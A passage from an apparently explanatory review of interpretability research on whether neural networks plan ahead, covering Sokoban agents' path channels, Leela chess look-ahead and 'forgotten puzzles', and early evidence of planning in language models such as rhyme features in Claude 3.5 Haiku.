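The researchers made this change by multiplying the weights through which each layer receives hidden states, from the layer before it and from its own previous tick, by 1.2. Without further training, the agent solved the 40-by-40 maze and zigzags of up to 25 by 25. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 maze as 1.4, but the appendix reports that 1.2 solved it and that the plan got stuck with 1.4.) Too large a factor strengthens wrong paths along with right ones, and the agent can no longer abandon the wrong ones.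 On much larger boards, the plan still faded even with the larger weights.

It is impressive that one number, chosen because of a theory about the mechanism, extended the agent's reach this far. But the researchers scaled every connection between hidden states, including those of the unlabelled channels, rather than the extension kernels alone. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The experiment therefore supports the idea that fading activations limit the plan's length, but it is weaker evidence that the extension kernels alone are responsible.

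### How much of a transition model is there?

A complete transition model of Sokoban would take a board and an action and return the next board. The extension kernels contain part of such a model. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and that a box about to be pushed right could have come from the square to its left.

The extension kernels encode only some of Sokoban's rules. They contain no information about where the walls are; the stopping signals provide that. When the researchers replaced the negative signal at one wall with a positive one, the planned path went straight through the wall. The kernels also don't check whether the agent can get behind the box for the next push. Along with the rules, they encode a habit of favoring straight pushes over turns, although nothing in Sokoban makes a straight push more possible than a turn.

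The researchers found no single representation of the board as it would be after a planned push. The network deals with each box separately. But in the experiments by Bush and colleagues, adding a later step in a corridor changed what the agent did with the box at the corridor's entrance, so the plans for different boxes must affect each other. The kernels described so far don't fully explain how.

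Taufeeque and colleagues also count the erasing of completed moves as evidence of a transition model. This seems generous, because the network erases a move only after it has seen the new board, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

The 2025 title claimed "a transition model and value function", and the paper presented the agent as an example of a learned optimiser. In the 2026 abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", which fits the evidence better.

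### What the account leaves out

The researchers describe their reverse-engineering as partial, and some of the gaps are large. They don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, which it sometimes does to save steps. A small change to an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can make the agent choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when a box and a target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

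The 21 unlabelled channels may be involved in planning. They seem to matter more on difficult levels, and they are related to the plan. In the check that reproduced activations from simple features, adding future moves to those features raised the average correlation for these channels from 16% to 40%.

The kernels are also less regular than the example suggests. The clear pattern of forward and backward extension appears when the researchers average many kernels. When they looked at the individual kernels that connect the "down" channels for boxes, they found the ideal pattern in many but not most of them. The average may capture what the kernels do jointly without describing each one.

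Nearly all the detailed work concerns one network. To see whether it was typical, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights, and labelled their channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and each had 28 to 36 planning channels. Although the automatic method had an F1 of only 73.7% for finding the box and agent channels that the researchers had labelled by hand, the main features don't appear to be specific to one training run.

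Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained related Sokoban agents that make only one pass through their layers before each action. Probes could read the agent's future movements in versions with two and four layers. The two-layer agent began with a less complete plan but caught up within a few steps. Anokhin and colleagues decoded these plans but didn't examine the kernels, so it's unclear whether these agents extend their paths in the same way.

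## Do these networks compare alternatives, or follow one line?

The Sokoban agent can build a route from a box to a target, but that alone isn't search. A system that searches explicitly would represent at least two candidates together, compute where each one leads, and choose based on how the results compare. Good play and sensible changes of plan don't establish that a system does this, because simpler mechanisms can produce both.

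### Three ways to choose a route

Suppose that a box can reach the last empty target by a short route of four squares or a long one of six. The final push earns 11 points in all, and each step costs 0.1. If we ignore the steps the agent takes to get behind the box, the short route is worth 11 − 0.4 = 10.6 points and the long one 10.4. Three invented agents might choose between them like this:

- The *comparer* calculates both totals and takes the route with the higher one.
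- The *racer* extends both routes by one square per tick and takes whichever reaches the target first.
- The *reviser* traces the more direct route and looks for another only if it hits a wall.

All three take the short route. If someone puts a wall across it, all three switch to the long one. Telling them apart requires a look inside or an intervention:

| What the researcher does | Comparer | Racer | Reviser |
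| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the routes halfway through | Two routes | Two routes | One route |
| Gives the long route a head start of three squares | Takes the short route | Takes the long route | Takes the short route |
| Lowers the total stored for the short route to 9 | Takes the long route | Has no total to lower | Has no total to lower |

Only the comparer meets the full requirement. Many programmers would still say that the racer searches, since it works much like breadth-first search, a standard way to find shortest paths. Breadth-first search gives the right answer as long as every square takes the same time to cross.

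Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing which states to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. The full Leela engine, with its external search, has all four. The open question is whether the network does anything similar by itself.

### Two promising lines in one chess position

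The experiments by Jenner and colleagues can't answer this, because they all follow the principal variation.

Cruz therefore looked for positions with two known lines. He started with just over 4 million Lichess puzzles and set a long list of conditions, including these:

- Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one follow-up at least 70%.
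- One of the two lines is the principal variation, and it doesn't end in checkmate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions. For patching, Cruz also needed corrupted boards on which both first moves were still legal but much less attractive.

Here, A is the main line and B is the alternative. Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. This is unsurprising, since Leela scores a move partly from the square where it lands. More interestingly, patching the square of B's *third* move often raised the log odds of A's first move too, and this also held with A and B swapped. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several sequences of moves.

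There is a cheaper explanation for the rise, since Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose A and B have 45% each, all other moves share 10%, and a patch lowers B's score by 1 without affecting any other score. B's weight shrinks by a factor of *e*, from 0.45 to about 0.17, and the total falls to about 0.72. Dividing by this new total gives:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
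| A | 45% | 63% |
| B | 45% | 23% |
| All other moves | 10% | 14% |

The log odds of A rise by 0.73, although A's score hasn't changed. So a rise in A's log odds doesn't show that the network compared the two lines before scoring the moves.

A better measure would be the probability of A relative to some unrelated move C. In the example, both grow by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. If patching B's third square raised A's probability relative to C's, information about line B would have affected A's own score. Cruz uses log odds, which mix this effect with the one that comes from the arithmetic.

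His result still suggests that Leela represents two lines at once, which is the first requirement for comparing them. Both lines fail on the corrupted board, so if B's third square held only general information, such as "this position has got worse", patching it should have hurt A about as much as B. Since A often rises instead, the square probably holds information mainly about line B.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Cruz shows patching results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Despite the filter, the two first moves also had noticeably different probabilities in about half to two thirds of the puzzles.

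In these puzzles, the attention head L12H12 seems to carry information from each line's third square to the same line's first square, and little between lines, so it provides no evidence that the lines interact. If Leela compares the lines, it may do so only at the end, when the softmax converts their scores into relative probabilities.

Every network that picks one option ends with a step like this, including one that has memorised a score for each kind of move. Leela compares lines only if each score reflects how well its line turns out. To test this, researchers could take positions in which B's third move captures a knight, and replace that square's vector with the one from a board where the piece is a queen. If Leela evaluates the end of the line, it should give B's first move a higher score, even when the player can't capture the piece right away.

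Cruz also found ten puzzles in which the same first two moves allow two different mating moves. He reports that both options reinforce the first move through L12H12, though the head's contribution is limited. This looks more like adding up favourable signs than comparing outcomes, because if one mate is certain, a second adds nothing to the value of the first move. A second mate would add value, however, if the network's assessment of the first were uncertain.

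Cruz found no suitable Lichess puzzles in which two different first moves each force mate, so he composed his own positions. In these, L12H12 did connect the third square of one line with the first square of the other. Cruz suggests that the network may be evaluating several winning lines in a sophisticated way. It could equally mean that the head draws on any square where mate threatens, regardless of line. Leela doesn't always play either mate in these positions, so they are not the best test of whether it carefully compares lines. Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

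### The dispute over Leela's winning estimates

One reader had objected that Leela may only recognise complicated patterns. That reader later tested the network without examining its activations, using Leela's estimate of its chance of winning, which is separate from its choice of move. A player who has worked out that a sacrifice leads to checkmate should be almost certain of winning, but one who chooses the sacrifice because it looks promising need not be.

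The critic collected 193,704 composed chess problems from a German association of problem composers. After removing problems with unusual rules and checking the solutions with a conventional engine, the critic kept 1,895 that have exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. But in the solved problems that end in a forced mate, its average winning estimate was only about 40%, however long the mate was. When it chose a wrong move, the estimate was about 30%. In solved problems where White was far behind in material, the average estimate was around zero.

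Leela also solved long mates more often than short ones. If it were calculating, it should solve long mates less often, since a longer line offers more chances to go wrong. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success with puzzles, but allowed that it might occasionally contribute.

Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which may find the first move only because it happens to look natural. This is why Jenner's study discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it selects positions networks are bad at. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but didn't think the test had ruled out a larger role.

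The low winning estimates are good evidence that Leela usually doesn't calculate these problems through to mate. They are less informative about partial look-ahead over two or three moves. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square also lowered the winning estimate, so in some positions the estimate depends on a later move. The result about long mates is weaker evidence, because the critic's own explanation is that composers tend to give short mates more surprising first moves.

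Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. The critic used the word "search" because it implies going through possible outcomes, and expected a turning point at which a network discards stored patterns in favour of a general algorithm. Jenner didn't see such a point on the spectrum from a look-up table to an exhaustive search, but if there were one, he would probably put Leela below it, with most of its parameters storing knowledge and patterns. So neither of them holds that Leela works through many lines and compares the results.

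The critic also proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt to them quickly, while patterns learned from ordinary chess should help less. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly by reusing something closer to patterns than to general look-ahead. The critic conceded that the result would be hard to interpret.

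### Plans that the Sokoban agent abandons

The case for evaluation is stronger in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues looked for signs of it by watching how the decoded arrows changed in handmade levels. In one level, the arrows at first show a box going down through a corridor to a target. This is the shortest route, but it can't work because the box would block the corridor. The agent couldn't get behind the box to push it further, or reach another box that it still has to move. Over the following ticks, the arrows change to show a longer route that avoids the corridor.

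In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of these boxes can't reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the plan changes to send the other box elsewhere.

Bush and colleagues give five examples of each kind. In all of them, the plan changes from one that would fail to one that could work, so the consequences must somehow affect the plan. But the reviser would also behave like this, because it only needs to detect that a route fails, which doesn't require ranking the routes that work.

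The researchers also changed the walls after an episode had begun. In five examples they added a wall that blocked the planned route, and each time the agent formed another. In five others they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three cases and kept the longer one in two. An agent that compares alternatives should have switched in all five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent treats some routes as complete and in no need of further search. That would fit an agent that revises a single plan, or one in which several routes compete and one has already won.

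So few chosen examples can't show how often the agent overlooks a better route. The probes also give only one answer per square, so if two candidate routes lead away from a box in different directions, they can show only one of them, even if the network represents both.

### Two paths at once, until one wins

The path channels don't have this limitation, because each direction has its own channels. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appear during the agent's first step, with similar activations in the "down" and "right" channels on the box's square. Both then grow, but by the end of the second step the path that starts with "down" dominates and the other is fading.

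Kernels that connect the channels for different directions produce this competition. On each square, a channel strengthens itself and subtracts from its rivals. With invented weights, the rule for a box's square might be

D ← 2D − R

R ← 2R − D

where D and R are the activations for "down" and "right", and the network keeps both between 0 and 1. The last two columns of this table leave out the subtraction:

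| Tick | D | R | D, no competition | R, no competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The subtraction makes a small lead grow until only one direction is left. Both directions remain active without it, and the same happened in the real network when Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two channels to zero.

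This is much clearer evidence of several candidates than anyone has found in Leela. The network holds two routes for the same box, and the researchers identified the weights that select one of them. Most of the four networks they trained from different starting weights have a similar pattern of connections. The two routes compete only in the short-term channels, so the competition doesn't erase plans for later pushes.

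In this level, though, the routes are equally good, and "down" wins because its channel strengthens itself slightly more than the channel for "right" does. To learn whether the network evaluates routes, we need to know what makes a path strong when one route is better than the other.

### How a dead end weakens a path

The kernels that extend a path also carry along it the negative activation from walls, so a dead end at one end can weaken the path all the way back to a fork.

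Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in a level of 20 by 20 squares. A path grows backward from the target until it reaches a fork, where it could go straight or turn. It goes straight, as paths usually do, then meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. Negative activation spreads from the second wall back towards the fork and weakens the path that went straight. The other path from the fork then becomes active and connects with the one growing from the box.

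To test whether the negative activation was responsible, the researchers made it positive near the second wall. The network no longer backtracked, and the planned path went through the wall. They then repeated the intervention on positions from 512 levels where part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in a single step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. The intervention prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

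So the network computes something about where a candidate leads, and the result changes which candidate it chooses. But here it computes only whether a route gets through. At the fork in this level, it also follows one branch well ahead of the other, much as the reviser would.

### Is the strength of a path a value?

In reinforcement learning, a Q function gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts well afterwards. If the world is predictable and future rewards count as much as present ones, then

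Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the state that follows, and *a′* stands for the actions available there. An agent with a correct Q function can simply take the action with the highest value. For the box with two routes, the first push has a value of 10.6 along the short route and 10.4 along the long one.

Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path channels to a Q function. Each box channel assigns a number to pushing a box in one direction from one square. Targets raise these numbers and obstacles lower them. These effects spread along the path, as information about reward does in the equation. The competition then favours the highest number.

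In a Q function, each extra square would lower a route's value by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's path strengths don't appear to include this penalty. Instead, like the racer, the agent prefers short routes because of timing. A path grows only a few squares per tick, so a shorter one usually connects the box to the target first, becomes stronger and suppresses its rivals.

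The researchers tested whether a head start would let a longer route win, using a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. Before the agent's first step, they wrote most of both routes into its memory, stopping each two squares short of the target. Both routes then extended to the target. The agent took the longer one, which had arrived with the higher activation, and lost 0.6 points for the six extra squares.

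This result matches what the table of invented agents predicts for a racer, but it comes from a single level, and the intervention makes it harder to interpret. If path strengths are values, writing in both routes also gave both high values, and even a comparer might choose badly with the wrong values. But a comparer that recalculated its totals at each tick should have corrected them, and the agent didn't. The agent does sometimes make such corrections, so a head start doesn't always decide the outcome. In the group's earlier probing study, it dropped a roundabout route for a shorter one as soon as the researchers stopped writing the longer route in.

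Another experiment suggests that the network evaluates paths by whether they connect a box to a target. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels. With nobody to push the boxes, no route can earn any reward, so a correct Q function would value all routes equally. The probes still found routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later disappeared. The training data included no such levels, so the network's response to them may not reveal much about normal play.

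The agent produces an estimate of future reward as a separate output that helps with training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the length of the plan affects the predicted reward, but there is no evidence that this prediction helps choose the plan.

The agent therefore represents alternatives, checks them against obstacles and selects one through competition, but nobody has shown that it calculates each route's value. Whether it does makes little difference in ordinary Sokoban, because every step carries the same penalty and the first path to connect is usually the shortest. The distinction would matter if some squares carried larger penalties than others, so it also affects whether anyone could give the agent a different objective.

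The researchers' description has become more cautious, though not consistently. The 2025 version has "value function" in its title, and its abstract supports the term by saying that the size of the activations determines when the network backtracks and which branch survives. The same is true of the racer's paths, since a number can decide which path wins without measuring how good that path is. The retitled version says that the path channels "bear similarities" to a value function, and it lists the missing step cost and the competition's built-in biases as differences.

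A later paragraph of the same version still refers to the agent's "learned value function" and presents the agent as proof that learned optimizers exist. The agent meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer only if a race between paths counts as ranking possibilities and "connect this box to a target" counts as the objective.

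## Can a network find the right line and still not play it?

The tests of look-ahead in Leela used puzzles that the network solves, so its look-ahead and its choice of move always agreed. Jenner and colleagues left open how look-ahead combines with any simpler rules of thumb Leela has learned. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, revised in 2026, Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles in which look-ahead and such rules seem to conflict. Leela ranks the winning move first partway through the network but not at the output. They argue that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that a late preference for safe play overrides it.

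### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally computes move probabilities from the activations after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same output step to the activations after an earlier layer, to show which move the network would play if it stopped there. (A logit is a score before the softmax turns it into a probability.) The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*.

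The method assumes that earlier layers store information in the format that the output step expects. Barez and colleagues note that the formats may differ greatly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some language models, and proposes training a small translator for each layer. But such a translator learns to reproduce the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues, who were looking for disagreements with that output, did not use one. Leela rescales its activations in every layer, so they kept the remaining layers' rescaling and set everything else those layers would add to zero.

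This gives a complete set of move probabilities for each layer, so each layer can play chess. In a tournament between them, the moves read after layer 0 (the first of 15) earned a rating of 609. The rating was 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The last layers therefore greatly improve Leela's play overall, even though they replace the right move with a wrong one in some puzzles.

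### A checkmate that loses its lead

In one puzzle, the player can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses. The logit lens gives these probabilities for the capture and for the move that Leela finally chooses, a queen retreat to c8:

| Read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | under 0.1% |
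| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases "forgotten puzzles". They filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, then kept those whose winning first move was Leela's top choice after some earlier layer but not at the output. Leela also had to assign at least 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can play the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they selected 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, using similar criteria.

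This example is more extreme than most. Across the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the winning move falls from 26.2% after layer 13 to 15.9% at the output. In more than half of them, the winning move is already no longer the most probable move by layer 13.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on these puzzles. As before, patching showed that the 3rd move's target square mattered most in the middle to late layers, and the 1st move's target square mattered most after layer 11.

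The single attention weight in L12H12 that links these two squares also still had an effect. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example, removing it cut the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

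Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on the solved ones. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the gap may be partly because their moves are harder to guess.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects on the forgotten puzzles than on the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the winning move starts at a lower probability, so its log odds can't fall as far. Log odds have no lower limit in principle, but Leela gives even hopeless moves a little probability, about 0.2% in the example, which corresponds to log odds of about −6.2. The median winning move starts at 79.5% in the solved puzzles (log odds of 1.4) and at 15.9% in the forgotten ones (−1.7). A fall to 0.2% would therefore lower the log odds by 7.6 in the solved puzzles but only 4.5 in the forgotten ones.

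The corrupted boards for patching also differed. In solved puzzles, the corruption had to push the winning move below 10%, a fall of about 3.6 from the median start. Many forgotten moves already start near or below 10%, so the researchers required a fall of only 1.0. Patching one square usually transfers only part of the difference between two boards, so a milder corruption leaves less to transfer.

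### Did look-ahead produce the early answer?

These tests show that look-ahead influences the winning move's probability, but not that it made that move the top-ranked one. In the example, the queen capture already ranks first after layer 0, long before L12H12 can contribute.

A simpler explanation is that the early layers favor captures and checks. In another forgotten puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice that captures on g7 and wins the queen. This move ranks first after layer 0 with 53%, but a bad capture by the queen ranks second with 27%. The winning move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a crude preference for such moves would often find it by luck. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives a related account of language models, in which early layers make guesses that later layers refine. Luck can also affect which puzzles count as forgotten,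 because ranking the winning move first after just one earlier layer is enough.

The rise from 60.3% to 88.3% at layer 12 in the example looks more like a contribution from look-ahead, since L12H12 is in that layer. To test this more generally, Sandmann and colleagues removed the look-ahead weight and read the moves after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the winning move still led at that point and patching the 3rd target square had an unusually large effect. They counted how often the winning move lost its lead:

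| What they set to zero | Winning move loses its lead |
| --- | --- |
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

The head L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. When the researchers instead removed the largest other weight in each of the two heads, the winning move lost its lead in 7.5% of puzzles.

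This is the best evidence that look-ahead supports the answer inside the network, but it covers a selected quarter of the forgotten puzzles, and even there the move kept its lead in more than half of them. The real share that depends on look-ahead could be higher, since the information may also travel by other routes. But the winning move's median probability at this point was only 39%, so a modest change was often enough to displace it.

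As with the composed problems, Leela's low estimate of its chance of winning in forgotten puzzles suggests that it hadn't calculated the line to its end. Before the winning move, the estimate averages 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. In the position after that move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the example, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

Sandmann and colleagues reply that Leela learned this estimate from the results of its own games, so a win it is unlikely to play should raise the estimate only slightly. To check, they averaged Leela's estimates after each legal move, weighting each by the move's probability. This gave 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The estimate could therefore be low even if look-ahead had found the win. But it would also be low if Leela had followed only part of the line, so this doesn't support the claim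 that the network has internally solved the puzzle.

### A late shift towards safe play

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safety. To measure this, they used hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine from 2016. Four of the terms concern safety, covering how safe each player's king is and what threats each player poses.

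If π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move *m*, and *c* is one of these terms, the layer's preference is

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of the player's king by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the attack 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference of 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = −15. If the final layer gives the attack only 10%, its preference is +15.

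On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift isn't necessarily a fault, because many attacks fail and the later layers produce much stronger moves.

To test whether the shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network against it. For each safety term, they computed the direction in activation space that most increases the full network's preference for that term. They scaled it by a strength α, measured relative to the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and added it to the activations of all 64 squares. The best setting opposed the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. This is a large change, since the added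 vector was half as long as an average activation vector in that layer.

On 10,000 general puzzles, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Fifty random directions, tested the same way, did substantially worse on average. After the researchers removed 53 puzzles that also appeared among the general ones, the same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

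Steering much earlier in the network worked almost as well, and the results also support the idea of a late override. When the researchers increased the preference for exposing the opponent's king at layer 2, the winning move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers. About three quarters of the move's gain in log odds came in the final layer, which suppressed it less than before.

### What the safety measures leave open

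With steering at layer 13, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had not ranked first after any layer. Together with the 62.4% recovery rate for forgotten puzzles in the same set, this implies that puzzles whose solution had never ranked first made up nearly half of the 519 gains. So steering does more than recover solutions that had already ranked first. It may make sacrifices and attacks more likely in general, which would help with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

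The logit lens may also have missed some of these answers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports an extreme example at one layer of a language model that reasons about chess. The plain logit lens recovered the piece about to move almost 0% of the time there, while a newer lens that first converts the activations into the last layer's format recovered it about 94% of the time.

Sandmann and colleagues considered whether their safety terms merely pick out certain types of move. Across 31 Stockfish terms, those that better distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But all four safety terms recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts, although the term for the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

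This makes a simple preference for certain moves a less likely explanation, but "safety" is still a human label for whatever the vector changes. Stockfish's terms are calculated from the position immediately after a move. A queen sacrifice can therefore look dangerous because the opponent can take the queen, even if taking it allows mate. Steering against the opponent's threats might weaken a general preference for safety, or only a tendency to avoid leaving pieces where the opponent can take them. The steering results don't show which, because the researchers haven't identified the parts of the network that implement the preference.

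### Is the training objective to blame?

Leela learned to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search also selected the safe moves, Leela would be playing as it was trained to. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on each forgotten puzzle with its original settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The training target for these positions would therefore have been the winning move.

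The researchers attribute the failure to the network rather than to its objective. These positions probably never occurred in training, and a preference that works well in ordinary games seems to carry over to positions where it is wrong.

This is convincing for the individual positions, but training minimises the average error over many positions, and a computation that makes a few of them worse can still lower that average. Using the training loss, the researchers measured how far the moves read after layer 13 and after the final layer were from the training target. The final layer raised the loss from 1.72 to 2.22 in forgotten puzzles but lowered it from 1.03 to 0.52 in solved puzzles, of which there are nearly three times as many. This difference is partly built in, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final layer got them right. Still, the training objective favours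 keeping Leela's final layer.

When the full engine searches 800 positions, it corrects the mistake and plays the winning move in 97.8% of forgotten puzzles, so the override matters most when the network plays without search.

### One influence among several

In the queen puzzle, the look-ahead weight multiplies the odds of the winning move by about six, but Leela still retreats. An intervention can therefore show that look-ahead has a causal effect without showing that it decides the move. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead.

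A bias towards checks may also have favoured the winning move in the puzzles the network solved, with look-ahead adding only the little extra needed to choose it. How much each contributes probably varies from position to position, as Cruz found for look-ahead. Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, although the causal tests cover only one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites a study that found a similar pattern in language models, where misleading examples in the prompt caused accuracy to peak in the middle layers and then decline.

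Researchers could test the proposed conflict more directly by steering Leela so that it solves a forgotten puzzle, then removing the look-ahead weights while the steering stays on. If Leela then misses the winning move again, steering had allowed look-ahead to determine the choice. If Leela still plays it, a stronger tendency to attack may have been enough.

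## Do language models hold plans that can be read and changed?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so choosing a token is like making a move in a game. Looking ahead would mean choosing the current word because of a word that comes later. Much ordinary text doesn't require this, since a writer can start a sentence without knowing how it will end. So researchers have concentrated on cases where a later word constrains earlier ones, such as rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an".

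### Later words in a single activation vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much one activation vector reveals about the words beyond the next one. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the vector for "in" from one layer into a run on an unrelated prompt. If the model then wrote "New York", the vector must have carried the necessary information.

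This worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with one they had trained to bring out the information. For the token after the next one, the method matched GPT-J's prediction more than 48% of the time, while a baseline using only how often tokens follow each other scored 20.1%. The middle layers gave the best results for that token, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

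The vector may still not represent "York" as a future word. GPT-J's later layers do part of the decoding, and they receive the word "New" before they have to produce "York". The vector might encode only that the text is about the location of Madison Square Garden, in which case "York" is decodable just because it follows from the current subject. The transplant also doesn't test whether "York" influenced the choice of "New". So the experiment supports only the first of the five claims, that the future is decodable.

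### Information prepared for later

Activations at one word can help with later words because attention lets the later positions read them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for this. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the present word. In "breadcrumbs", what the network computes for the present word also happens to help later.

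To separate the two, they changed how the network learns. Let ℓ(j) be the error in predicting the word at position *j*, and θ(i) the weights as the network uses them at position *i*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i), over all positions i and all j ≥ i

The terms with *j* greater than *i* train the network to compute things at position *i* that reduce the error at the later position *j*. "Myopic" training keeps only the terms with *j* = *i*. The network can still read its earlier activations, but it no longer learns to prepare them for later use. If it does worse than an ordinary network, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

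Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers and at each step must output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it is better to compute each sine as its number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current output. The ordinary network did this, and probes could read the sine of the current number after the first layer. When the task called for the sum 30% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

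The difference was much smaller for real text. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. The difference grew with size among the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, those experiments started with models that had already had ordinary training.

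The test shows why information is present, not whether that information is a plan, so it doesn't establish that small language models hardly look ahead. A model might represent "accountant" and therefore write "an". Myopic training would encourage that representation too, because it helps with the present word. The sines in the artificial task, by contrast, are prepared for later but don't represent any future action. An average over ordinary text could also hide a mechanism that matters mainly in poems.

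### Two rhymes before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a mechanism in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had trained a second network to break Haiku's activations down into "features", each of which should ideally respond to a single concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

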